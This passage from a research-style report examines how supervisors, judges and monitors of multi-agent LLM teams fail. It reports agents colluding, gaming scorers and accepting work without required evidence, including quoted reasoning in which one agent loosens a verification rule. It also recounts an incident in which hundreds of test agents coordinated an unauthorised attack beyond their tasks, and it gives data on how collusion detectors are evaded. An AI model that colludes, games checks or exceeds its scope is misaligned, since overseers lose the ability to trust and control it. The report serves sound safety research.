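Chen and colleagues also give a rule that guarantees reliable decisions under noise, but it needs many more evaluations than the five-run check. To keep the chance of error at 5% per decision, a checker has to evaluate the old and new versions about 220 times each before accepting a measured improvement of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover the five-run check, so the evidence for that check is its performance in the experiment.

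### Repairing real software

On the 500 problems of SWE-bench, Chen and colleagues had two coding agents work on a shared repository for up to three rounds. With the model Kimi K2.5, the team that accepted every note solved 58.4% of the problems, while the team that put notes through a grounded check solved 72.2%, or 69 more problems. Both teams had the same budget, so this is good evidence that accepting notes unchecked can make a team solve far fewer problems.

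The evidence that a checked team beats one agent is much weaker. A single agent with Kimi K2.5 solved 70.8% of problems in a public leaderboard run, only seven fewer problems than the checked team, but this was not a controlled comparison. In a controlled comparison using a DeepSeek model, the single agent solved 68.2% and the checked team 71.4%. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, so chance could explain the 3.2-point gap.

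The tests may also have given the team an advantage. The team's checker used the repository's test harness, and the official harness determined the score. If both harnesses ran the same tests, the team could discard a patch that was going to fail, which the single agent could not do.

The grounded check in these experiments is a rule in ordinary code that compares two measurements. A developer could attach the same rule to a single agent, so the results support giving a system access to tests but do not show that it needs another language model to supervise it.

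### What the records of failed runs show

Researchers can also look for the causes of failure in traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of 14 kinds of failure with the help of six human experts. They then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks and grouped the failures into three categories:

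- **Specification, 44.2%:** faults in how the system defines tasks and roles, or in how agents follow those definitions.
- **Misalignment between agents, 32.4%:** breakdowns in how agents communicate and work together.
- **Verification, 23.5%:** checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

Other papers often quote slightly different shares. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from a smaller set of just over 200 traces. The order of the categories is the same.

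Better checking could prevent more than a quarter of failures, because a thorough final test can catch a faulty program even if the fault began with an unclear instruction. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, and they report a gain of 15.6% in task success after adding a further verification step. But when a verifier rejects a program built to the wrong specification, the specification still needs correcting, and the orchestrator that wrote it may not detect the error.

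The shares are uncertain because researchers usually rely on language models to label such large collections. When *MAESTRO* (2026) tested this by giving several models the same final response and correct answer, the models disagreed about the detailed cause of failure. Some executions finish without any error message, so the person or model assigning the label has little evidence of what went wrong.

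*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures that arise when agents deliberate over several rounds, and proposes using the categories to detect failures early. But it deliberately studies runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same miscommunication occurs in runs that succeed.

### One agent compared with a supervised team

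To find out whether a supervisor helps, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without one. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this for 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They kept the prompts and tools the same and gave a single agent more rounds of reasoning to match a team's total budget.

In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, several agents worked without communicating, and the system joined their outputs. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work, checked the results and combined them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over models and rounded. Some figures for independent teams are calculated from the relative changes Kim and colleagues report.

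| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal commands | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Teams with an orchestrator did better than independent teams on five of the six tasks, but clearly better than a single agent on only one. The unweighted average across the six tasks is 45.5% for a single agent, 38.0% for independent teams and 44.0% for teams with an orchestrator. The paper's summary figures of 46.6%, 37.0% and 46.3% match the averages that exclude software repair and terminal commands.

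The independent teams were also a weak baseline. The system joined their agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so a wrong answer could go straight into the result. Part of the orchestrator's advantage may come simply from comparing answers, which a vote could do with less computation. Teams of equals that debated their answers did slightly better than the orchestrated teams on office tasks, web research and planning.

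Whether the task could be split mattered most. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, a second can search company filings and a third can assess operations, and none has to wait for the others. In the planning task, a single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The orchestrated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs needed no separate agent. Messages between the agents used up reasoning that the team needed for the task.

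Orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 reasoning turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, but the orchestrator reduced some kinds of error. Context omissions, in which an agent overlooks something already established in the record, affected 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent runs and 8.3% of orchestrated ones. The reduction was smaller for accumulated calculation errors, which affected 20.9% to 24.1% of single-agent runs and 18.3% of orchestrated ones.

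Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for orchestrated teams. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. In the simple averages above, independent teams failed tasks at 1.14 times the rate of a single agent, and orchestrated teams at 1.03 times. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, their amplification measure did not significantly predict performance on its own.

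### How strong a single agent has to be

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors to correct while the coordination overhead remains. This reasoning is plausible, and the results for planning and software repair fit it. The results for terminal commands and office tasks do not. On terminal commands, a single agent solved only 34%, but the orchestrated team still did worse. On office tasks, a single agent already solved 63%, but debating teams gained about 3.5 percentage points.

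There are also statistical reasons not to treat 45% as a fixed limit. It comes from a regression that explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results. The term that makes additional agents less useful as the single agent improves was significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They describe it as a directional pattern. For software repair and terminal commands, they used only 20 problems per combination, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

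The models date from 2025, and the strongest include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the reasoning behind the threshold is right, teams will stop helping on more tasks as models get stronger. A developer who upgrades the model should compare the team with a single agent again, since the supervisor may no longer be worth having.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding by Xu and others (2026) that single agents with the same tools and retrieved context often matched or outperformed teams at a much lower cost. Without the same context, a team may appear better simply because one of its members searched for information that the single agent never received.

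Kim and colleagues also tested which role should get the stronger model when a developer can't afford one for every role. On the web research task, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers even did better than a team of all strong agents, solving 42% of tasks compared with 32%, but this did not happen in the other two families. Overall, the experiment gives little support for spending most of the budget on the supervisor.

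### A supervisor that steps in only when needed

An orchestrator takes part in every task, which is one reason it is expensive. SupervisorAgent, introduced in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), watches an existing team and calls a language model only when a filter written in ordinary code finds an explicit error, a repetitive loop or an unusually long tool output. The model can then let the agent continue, give it a hint, replace the output with a corrected or shorter version, or start a separate fact check.

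For example, one agent was paging through a blog one screen at a time. The supervisor told it to use a search tool instead. On that task, the supervised team took 43% fewer steps and used over 70% fewer tokens.

The main test used GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty that require web browsing and other tools. The researchers added the supervisor to a team built with the Smolagent framework, and all agents used GPT-4.1. At the middle level, the supervisor cut the average number of tokens by 35% and the variance by 63%, which made token use more predictable.

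| GAIA level | Accuracy without supervisor | Accuracy with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.26% | 62.26% | −13.48% |
| 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | −34.64% |
| 3 | 19.23% | 26.92% | −29.23% |
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | −29.68% |

Overall accuracy did not change. The team with the supervisor answered two fewer questions correctly at level 2 and two more at level 3, and differences that small could easily be chance. When each system had three attempts per question, accuracy was 61.82% without the supervisor and 63.03% with it, a difference of two questions. The supervisor made this team cheaper to run, but the test does not show that it made the answers more reliable.

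The supervisor's own calls used about 15% as many tokens as the original team, and the reported savings already account for them. The supervisor could save so much because the original team was wasteful, averaging 528,000 tokens per question, compared with 371,000 under supervision. AWorld, another system in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, reached 60% accuracy with 128,000. A developer could therefore gain more by switching to a better design than by supervising a poor one.

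### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from somebody who makes different mistakes. Suppose a coder gets 20% of its jobs wrong and a supervisor misjudges 20% of the jobs it reviews. If their mistakes are independent, faulty code gets through on 4% of jobs. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

Faulty code gets through on 7.4% of jobs when the correlation is 0.21, and on 13.6% when it is 0.6. If the correlation is 1, the supervisor approves every faulty program, although it still judges 80% of jobs correctly. A developer who knows only the supervisor's accuracy cannot tell these cases apart.

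Using the same model for both roles is one source of correlated errors. If the model wrongly treats a library's months as numbered from one instead of zero, it will probably write a date filter with that mistake and then approve it. A different prompt may make the model more critical, but it doesn't supply the missing fact.

A second review by the same model can still find defects that the first missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when the same model reviewed twice, both reviews found only 52.2% of the defects that at least one of them found. Some of a model's misses come from randomness in its output, and repeating the review can reduce those, but it will not correct a false belief that appears in every review.

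Using a supervisor model from another company only partly reduces the risk that it shares the team's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

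In the same work, models judging other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have made the same mistake. This effect was particularly strong when both models came from the same provider or family. Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves. A weaker supervisor can therefore hold back a stronger worker by rejecting correct answers to questions the supervisor would have got wrong.

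Larger panels don't remove shared errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes gives the number of independent judges that would be just as informative:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 4.8 independent judges. The correlation was higher still among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better when a correct analysis did not. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before choosing a voting method.

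Changing the type of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are a cheaper and faster way to score work against written criteria. Both tended to make errors on the same items, even with more capable versions. The paper's data could not determine the cause, but the human raters may have been following conventions that were not in the criteria, in which case every judge would lack the same information.

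### Reviewers that lack the missing fact

A capable supervisor can do very badly without the right information, as a study of code review shows. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines coding agents that build on false assumptions. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs. Half of the programs were wrong, and each wrong program had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request.

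Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were strict, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers distinguished the two programs in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

Youden's J makes lenient and strict reviewers comparable. It is the share of wrong programs a reviewer rejects minus the share of correct programs it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects at random scores 0, however strict it is. None of the ten reviewers scored above 0.15.

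These were recent, capable models, so a lack of general coding ability is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers more likely lacked the information they needed to notice the broken assumption, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. The result applies only to the information they received in this experiment, and they might have done much better if they could have run the programs or inspected the surrounding system. A supervisor can also approve work without using the evidence it has, as discussed in the section on agents that check each other.

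### When supervision is worth its cost

Whether a check pays depends on how often the worker is wrong, how well the checker separates good work from bad, and what each outcome costs. Let e be the share of work that is faulty, h the share of faulty work that the checker catches and f the share of sound work that it rejects. If catching a fault saves L, rejecting sound work costs R and each check costs K, checking pays when

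e × h × L > (1 − e) × f × R + K.

Rearranging this gives the lowest error rate at which the check is worthwhile:

e = (fR + K) / (hL + fR).

Suppose a fault that gets through counts as a loss of 10, a false rejection as 1 and each check as 0.5. These values are invented, but the two reviewers described here are similar to those in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. A strict reviewer that catches 65% of faulty programs and rejects 50% of sound ones reduces the total loss if more than 14% of the work is faulty. For a lenient reviewer that catches 15% and rejects 5%, the threshold is 35%. For a good test that catches 90% and rejects 5%, it is 6%.

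A lower worker error rate weakens the case for a supervisor on both sides of the condition, because there are fewer faults to catch and more sound programs to reject by mistake. Supervision can still make sense for a very reliable worker if its mistakes are costly enough. If the cost of a fault rises to 100, as it might for software that handles payments, even the lenient reviewer is worthwhile when the worker's error rate is about 4%.

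The calculation assumes that checking does not change the work being checked. This is reasonable if the checker only looks at finished work, but not if the developer also splits the task among several agents. In the planning experiment, a single agent failed on 43% of tasks, while the team with an orchestrator failed on 72%, because dividing the task caused more failures than the orchestrator prevented. The leader's bound from the section on orchestrators does not show whether a task should be split at all, since it only compares ways of splitting it.

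A developer can separate these effects by testing one agent alone, then the same agent with a grounded check, then a full team, all with the same budget and information. To estimate h and f, the developer needs examples whose correctness does not depend on another model's opinion. The faulty examples should come from the team's own output, because the supervisor may easily spot bugs planted by a person but is most likely to miss those its own model tends to write.

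## What counts as collusion and how it is measured

A supervisor that approves faulty code may have missed the fault, or it may have found the fault and gained something by staying silent. The team delivers the same faulty code either way. Better tests help if the supervisor missed the fault, but if it gained from staying silent, its rewards need to change.

### A definition and four cases

Collusion is joint behaviour by some agents that serves an aim of their own and either worsens the team's result or breaks one of its rules. Behaviour is joint when what one agent does depends on what another does, or on what it expects the other to do. The aim is the agents' own when it brings them something the principal did not mean them to have, such as a reward for work they skipped.

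*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a similar definition for human markets and distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves meetings or messages, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match one another's moves. Collusion can therefore exist without an agreement, although an agreement is strong evidence of it.

| Case | Joint? | Own aim? | At the team's expense? | Collusion? |
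|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two auditors that run on the same model overlook the same fault | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two coders that never exchange messages learn to stay out of each other's files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Several agents openly argue for the design they prefer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A checker spares a colleague, which spares it in return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Auditors that share a blind spot and checkers that spare each other can leave identical records, in which two agents keep approving faulty work. A developer can tell the two cases apart by changing one agent and watching the other. If an auditor still overlooks the fault after a stricter model replaces its partner, the two auditors shared a blind spot. If a checker becomes strict once its colleague stops sparing it, it had been lenient in exchange for the colleague's leniency.

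The coders coordinate tacitly, which is harmless because it helps the team. The agents that state a preference are also harmless, since the principal can weigh their argument and reject it. But if those agents agreed to skip a required test to save themselves work, they would be colluding even if they did it openly, because they would be breaking a rule.

### When an agent can pay for silence

Gary Becker and George Stigler pointed out in 1974 that a lawbreaker can gain by bribing the official who enforces the law. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would reduce their income.

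In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole examined how such deals affect the information a principal receives. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, while the principal sees only that the parts arrive. If the worker and supervisor cannot make hidden payments to each other, the principal can give the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

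Hidden payments undo this arrangement, because the worker has a reason to pay for a good report and a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse. The pair do best by sending whichever report earns them the most money in total and splitting it, so the report no longer depends on the quality of the parts. In this extreme case, the supervisor is worthless to the principal. Tirole adds that the supervisor can become useful again if the principal observes a result that depends on quality and ties the supervisor's pay to it. In a software team, a grounded signal could serve as that result.

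Hidden payments usually lose some of their value before they reach the recipient. Suppose a coder gains 5 if the auditor leaves a flaw unreported, but only 80% of what the coder pays reaches the auditor. The coder would pay at most 5, which is worth 4 to the auditor, so the principal can prevent the deal by making a report worth more than 4. In general, if silence is worth G to the coder and a fraction k of its payment reaches the auditor, reporting must be worth more than kG to the auditor. The reward for a catch must exceed the best bribe, in addition to covering the cost of checking as it did in the inspection game.

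A harsher penalty for reported flaws makes bribery harder to prevent, because the coder avoids a larger penalty if the flaw goes unreported. If the principal adds 5 to the penalty, silence is worth 10 to the coder, and reporting must be worth more than 8 to prevent bribery.

If the reward for reporting is too high, the auditor can gain by paying the coder to plant flaws. Suppose a reported flaw leaves the coder 4 worse off than careful work. An auditor that earns more than 5 per report can pass on more than 4, which is enough to persuade the coder. The reward therefore has to be above 4 to prevent the bribe and below 5 to prevent planted flaws. If payments lost nothing on the way, it would have to be above 5 and below 4, so no reward would work.

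A principal can also follow Becker and Stigler and make the auditor lose something when a bribe is discovered. If later reviews expose one bribe in four, that loss must exceed 16 for the auditor's expected loss to outweigh a bribe worth 4.

The 80% in this example can vary. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design*, a 2004 paper that builds on Tirole's model, derives such losses from the supervisor's risk aversion and finds that they depend on how much is at stake.

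The timing of a deal also matters. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor that misreports what it found from one that accepts a payment to stop looking. An auditor that hides a failed test leaves a test log that contradicts its report, but one that stops testing leaves no such contradiction and appears to be saving money, which is a legitimate reason to skip tests.

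### What takes the place of money

Tirole expected most hidden transfers among people to be non-monetary. Language-model agents rarely have money to give each other, but in a team, a shared reward, shared weights or repeated favours could serve the same purpose as those transfers.

The designer may create a shared reward by accident. If an auditor receives half of what the coder earns from approved programs, it gains 2.5 by staying silent about the flaw in the example, even without a deal. Reporting must then be worth more than 2.5 to outweigh the designer's own rule. The designer can remove this reward for silence by basing the shared reward on whether the software works instead of whether the auditor approves it.

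Copies of one model can cooperate without an agreement because they share weights. The copies that Sinishaw and colleagues tested, for example, often cooperated without exchanging a message. A model checking its copy's work might be lenient in the same way. This leniency would be hard to distinguish from a shared mistake, because replacing one copy with a different model changes both its errors and its leniency.

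Favours over time need memory and a future. Suppose reporting a colleague earns a checker 4 now but ends an arrangement in which the colleague's leniency is worth 1 on every later task. If the chance of another task together is always p, the arrangement is worth on average

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

This is more than 4 when p is above 80%. Tirole likewise argues that long relationships help coalitions hold together, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and rotate their inspectors. Moving auditors between teams lowers p, but they still share weights if they all run on the same model.

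### Regret and private channels in Colosseum

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a system for measuring collusion in teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. The agents schedule meetings, run hospital departments or divide software tasks. In the software version, each agent knows its own skills and free time, discusses the tasks with the others and then claims one task or none. The team scores points for finishing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims.

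The main measure is regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own action:

regretᵢ = max over xᵢ of rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x).

Here x is the set of actions the agents took, x₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i, and rᵢ is the part of the team's reward credited to agent i. If every agent has zero regret, the team is at a Nash equilibrium for these credited rewards.

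The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret inside it. If two coalition members each missed 1 point and the other four agents each missed 3, the advantage is 2. Nakamura and colleagues also measure how far the team's total reward falls below the best possible total. Separately, the language model GPT-5.4 scores the messages from 0 for no sign of collusion to 5 for clear collusion.

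Regret alone can't identify collusion. Two members may have lower regret because they happened to get tasks that suited them, and two incompetent agents can lower the team's reward without coordinating. Nakamura and colleagues, who tested 19 models, therefore compared each team with a matched control. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, kept all prompts and tasks the same, and never mentioned collusion. They call any resulting collusion "unprompted". In a second condition, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

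| Change from the control | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The 57.89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts any increase above zero. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, 11 or more of the 19 would show an increase about a third of the time. The average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect a reliable gain in what the pairs achieved.

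The message scores did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on average (0.35 to 0.71), so Nakamura and colleagues describe unprompted collusion mainly as attempted collusion in messages. Even that may be too strong. In one of their examples, an agent privately tells its partner that it will take an urgent task that fits its skills and suggests that they avoid duplicate claims, which is what the principal would want them to do. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

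A private channel may have helped pairs running on GPT-4.1 mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) with the channel in a longer test with 50 random seeds. The researchers chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first ten seeds, which makes an exaggerated estimate more likely, and they call the result exploratory.

Instructed coalitions did more damage when one member controlled something the others needed. In the hospital task, some coalitions were told to reduce the team's reward even if that lowered their own. When the agent that distributed supplies belonged to the coalition, the team's regret reached 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of departments alone did less harm, and almost none with one model. An orchestrator, which controls who does what, could plausibly do as much harm as the supplier, but none of these teams had one.

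### Honest groups that look like colluders

A detector that works on obvious colluders may also flag honest agents that resemble them. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds, then voted between the option the evidence favoured and a target option. In 1,000 episodes, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the target. Another 1,900 were honest, but many of these resembled collusion in one respect.

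| Honest group | Episodes | How it resembles collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that coordinate in private for a legitimate purpose | 600 | They have extra instructions and a private channel |
| Agents that refuse an instruction to collude | 300 | They have the colluders' instruction and invitation |
| Agents that openly prefer the target option | 150 | They want the same option as the colluders |
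| Committees under open pressure to cut costs | 150 | A public notice favours the same option |
| Ordinary committees | 700 | No special resemblance |

Most of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. A common measure of a detector's quality is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

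Mohsin and Rahman tested whether detectors could distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude. A probe trained by a published method had an AUROC of 0.46 on this comparison. A second detector, rebuilt from its published description, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated for a legitimate purpose. Earlier tests had missed this problem because they counted every agent instructed to collude as a colluder, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction.

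Adding honest look-alikes to the training data seemed to solve this and raised the AUROC to 1.00. But when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In a second task, where boards of agents reviewed flawed code changes, the same removal lowered it from 1.00 to 0.75. The removal also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the drop.

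Measuring detection after the vote can also inflate results. A simple rule that looks for votes for the target had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote, but there were no votes to check before it. For two language models that judged the conversation, AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. They had little evidence before the vote because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the target by then.

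Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe can detect the decision itself by giving agents the same instruction and letting each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes, the best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts. If 1% of episodes involved collusion, 10,000 episodes would produce 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Among honest agents, the probe most often flagged those that coordinated in private for a legitimate purpose.

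Nearly all the colluders in this study had been instructed to collude, and the main experiments used one model with 14 billion parameters. The probe did no better than chance on another group's recordings of agents that had colluded without instructions. A word counter scored 0.89 on the same recordings because those agents discussed their collusion openly. Developers may therefore need different detectors for collusion that follows hidden instructions and collusion that agents develop themselves.

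### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case outside a collusion experiment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran a security test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

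The behaviour meets all three conditions for collusion. The agents shared findings and gave one another assignments. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they aimed for a passing score anyway. They also broke the rule to work alone, and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. These agents sometimes believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have been sacrificing little.

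The incident provides little evidence about whether supervisors collude with the agents they supervise. The coordinator took on its role without any authority from the principal, and no agent had both the job of auditing the others and a reason to stay silent. The agents tried to fool the program that scored them rather than collude with it. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show how often agents collude. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warns that these agents were often unreliable.

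### Remedies from human markets

Idowu and colleagues group human defences against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose a version of each for AI agents. They report no experiments of their own. Many of their examples come from markets, where firms are supposed to compete. In a team of agents that are supposed to cooperate, a measure that stops them from coordinating may also stop them from doing their job.

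Some simulation evidence supports sanctions. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs learned to keep prices high, but collusion fell close to zero as the penalty for charging more than the market average grew. That penalty depended on a price anyone could observe, whereas in a supervised team somebody first has to report the fault, and a larger sanction makes the supervisor's silence more valuable. A developer may also struggle to work out which agent to penalise.

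Leniency gives cartel members a reason to report each other. In a European case about truck prices, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. An equivalent scheme for agents would reward the first one to report collusion. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. The scheme also depends on each agent expecting that another might confess first, and copies of one model may instead expect each other to stay silent.

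The principal can use market design to make favours harder to return, by hiding the identities of checkers, changing their partners, or having them submit verdicts before they see anyone else's. These changes suit auditors, who don't need to know whose work they are checking, better than coders, who need to discuss how their modules fit together. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models, which may weaken the effect of shared weights, although models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

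Among governance proposals, the most useful for a supervised team is to separate oversight from operation, so that the people who train agents for performance do not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. This guards against developers who relax a check because it slows their agents down. Economists disagree about how much freedom to give supervisors. Tirole argues that the risk of coalitions pushes organisations towards impersonal rules, while *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with their workers.

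Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a language model read the private channel of an instructed coalition and posted any coordination it found on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But they prompted the model to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would also have exposed a pair that was only avoiding duplicate work, and the test included no such pairs.

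The second remedy was to give every agent a reliable record of the relevant facts, which did not require anyone to identify the colluders. Several agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings, and the record showed that colleague's calendar. Agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it, although the colluders kept sending the claim. Such a record works equally well against an honest mistake, but it can cover only facts that somebody outside the coalition has recorded.

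## How agents that check each other stop checking

Two coders in the software team could review each other's work instead of using a separate auditor. This arrangement, called peer verification, requires agents to keep checking even after a colleague's long run of good work. A 2026 experiment found that most pairs did not keep checking, although the agents were not bribed or told to cheat and had no private channel.

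*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses the repeated game from the first section, in which two agents exchange messages for five rounds, judge each other's work and keep private reflections for later episodes. The agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function meets its specification or answering a question from a database. The system keeps a raw log of every tool call.

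An agent may accept only after receiving its peer's complete log verbatim. Logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so five rounds carry about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule can only reject.

The agents see their reward and a review of whether each verdict was right. The researchers call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. *PROVE*, which builds on the same game, reports such acceptance in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

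### Why accepting pays

An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the peer's work is correct, and another 10 if the peer's verdict on the agent's work is correct. The reward does not depend on the log. If the peer's work is correct with probability p, an agent without evidence expects 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting.

*PROVE* studies Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that solves about 87% of these tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Over ten episodes, an agent that follows the rule can expect 13 points from its verdicts, while one that always accepts can expect 87.

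Alice expects more points from accepting Bob's work, whatever Bob decides about hers. If only the points mattered, mutual acceptance would be the only Nash equilibrium of an episode, and the agents could reach it without promises or favours.

The conflict arises because under the rule a rejection means that the evidence did not arrive, but the scoring counts it as a claim that the work is wrong. The agents have no third verdict for work they could not check.

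A principal could try to fix this by adding a penalty for harm. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses 1 + λ, where λ is the extra penalty. The average rewards without evidence are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p.

Accepting remains the better choice as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4. The penalty for accepting one piece of faulty work would have to be more than 12 times the reward for a correct verdict. The required penalty grows as agents become more competent, because faulty work becomes rarer and rejecting without evidence is wrong more often.

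| Share of work that is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A developer who trains agents with such a penalty has to keep adjusting it, because p differs between tasks and changes as the model learns. A large penalty for a rare event also makes training less stable.

The payoffs don't fully explain how models behave, though. On ten of the original task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and colluded in 85%, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%. Gemini and Gemma faced almost the same incentive, so they must differ in how readily they break the rule to get the reward.

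### How private notes loosen the rule

The models' weights are frozen during the game, so past rewards can influence an agent only through its memory. In the first episode, Qwen3.6-27B never accepts without the log. It rejects, learns that its verdict was wrong, and writes a reflection on why. After a few such episodes, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted, and the review confirmed its verdict.

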